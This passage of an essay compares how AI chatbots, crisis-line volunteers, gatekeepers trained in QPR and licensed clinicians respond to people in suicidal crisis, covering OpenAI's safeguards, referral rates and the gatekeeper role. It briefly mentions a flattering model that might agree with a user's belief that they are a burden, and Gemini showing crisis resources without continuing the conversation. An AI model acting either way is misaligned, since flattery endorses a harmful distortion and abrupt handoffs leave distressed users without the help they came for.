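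The employees' doubts about the study may have been sincere, so this episode doesn't prove that OpenAI put revenue first. Frances, a psychiatrist openly hostile to the company, argues that a safe product would be less engaging and therefore much less profitable. But unsafe products also cost companies money, through lawsuits and lost trust, and OpenAI did eventually add the reminders. Crisis lines face pressures too, such as long queues and funders' targets, but they rarely gain anything from a caller who can't stop calling.

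### Where an assistant has the advantage

Crisis-line work is tiring. In the survey by Willems and colleagues, 18% of the 543 volunteers had moderate or high distress, and half said they regularly or often had hardly any time for a break. Few planned to leave, but only 39% of the line's volunteers answered the survey, and some of the most distressed may already have quit. A model doesn't carry exhaustion from one conversation to the next, though its replies can get worse within a long one.

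Improvements can reach every user within days, including the many who are in no distress. An update that helps suicidal users could annoy hundreds of millions of others, and the developer might then withdraw it. When OpenAI tested its safety summaries, however, ordinary chats stayed about as good as before.

Developers can also run experiments that would be impossible on a crisis line. They can give a model the same conversation a thousand times and change one detail. They might find that the model asks about suicide when a user writes in English but not in Portuguese, or that it takes a young woman's despair more seriously than an old man's. Researchers could seldom isolate such differences in real calls, because no two callers are alike.

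Finally, a developer can keep complete records, and automated reviewers can search them. OpenAI reports that AI judges have found problems across millions of conversations, including some that users apparently had not noticed. Few outsiders can check such findings. At a March 2026 Partnership on AI workshop with more than 50 participants, some proposed that a neutral organization hold sensitive conversations for researchers to study. That would make OpenAI's claims easier to test, but it would also give another organization access to what people wrote in crisis.

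These advantages partly make up for the risk of shared errors. A fault that appears in every conversation is easier to find than one volunteer's bad habit. But developers benefit only if they test for the right fault before it affects many people.

### Gatekeepers and clinicians

A new crisis line can wait to open until it has enough supervisors, but ChatGPT already has users in crisis. Refusing to talk with them would also be a response, so OpenAI needs some standard for these conversations even if it can't match a crisis line's staffing. That standard could be modeled on lay responders, but it could also be modeled on gatekeepers or licensed clinicians.

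| | Gatekeeper | Lay responder | Licensed clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| How contact usually begins | In ordinary life | The caller seeks support | The patient seeks treatment |
| What follows a report of suicidal thoughts | Persuasion and a referral | An exploration of the danger and a plan for safety | Assessment, treatment and follow-up |
| Who can help with a hard case | Often nobody | A supervisor or colleague | Colleagues and specialists |
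| Who deals with serious mistakes | Often nobody | The crisis line | Employers, licensing boards and courts |

Gatekeepers, such as teachers or coworkers, learn a short routine called QPR, in which they question someone about suicide, persuade them to accept help and refer them to it. Saltz and Leibowicz relate that the stakeholder who suggested this role for chatbots was thinking of people who don't know about crisis lines or hesitate to call them.

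The gatekeeper role suits the start of the conversation better than the lay responder role does. Gatekeepers also meet people who were not looking for a crisis service, and they don't need a supervisor on duty. The role is limited enough for a developer to test thoroughly.

However, an AI system can easily keep only the gatekeeper's last step and skip the question and the persuasion. In February 2026, according to Saltz and Leibowicz, Google's Gemini responded to a message it had flagged as probable self-harm by showing crisis resources without continuing the conversation.

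Referral has limits even when it is done well. In one study, Lifeline counselors referred 654 callers to health care, and only about 42% had followed through two weeks later, although these callers had sought help and spoken to a trained person. In Ajmani and colleagues' smaller study of chatbot users, nobody reported contacting a helpline. The evidence on gatekeepers is mostly indirect. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* cites a 2025 review that found training changed gatekeepers' behavior, such as how often they intervened.

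If referrals worked much better, crisis lines would need more staff. If one in ten of the 1.8 million people contacted a line, that would add up to 180,000 contacts a week, nearly as many as 988 expects in total. A company whose safety plan depends on a crisis line's volunteers has a good reason to help fund the line. Whiteside argues that chatbot companies should put some of their money into services like 988 so that humans can take direct handoffs.

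Clinicians offer a higher standard than volunteers do. They have a duty of care that courts can enforce and can treat the cause of a crisis. They also learn to acknowledge a patient's pain while challenging a distorted belief. In Saltz and Leibowicz's example, a clinician invites a patient to examine the evidence for their belief that they are a burden. A nondirective volunteer might leave that belief alone, and a flattering model might agree with it.

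An assistant that presents itself as a clinician promises more than it can deliver. It has no license that can be revoked, seldom knows the person's history and can't arrange treatment. A user who believes they already have a therapist may also stop looking for one. Whiteside wants chatbots to act as "bridges" to people and practical tools, and to repeat that they are machines. Clinicians can miss suicidal thoughts too. Rottenberg had a therapist and did not tell her about them.

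The clinician's standard is more useful for the company than for the model. A developer can accept legal responsibility, have clinicians investigate serious failures, and protect health information even if its model doesn't diagnose or treat anyone.

The gatekeeper's routine covers what to do when a user first reveals distress, but it gives the model little guidance once the user refuses to call anyone. Unlike a friend who has learned QPR, an assistant can't sit with that person until morning, so it needs to know how to continue the conversation, how to recognize growing danger and when to bring in someone else. Crisis lines have spent decades writing rules for that situation.
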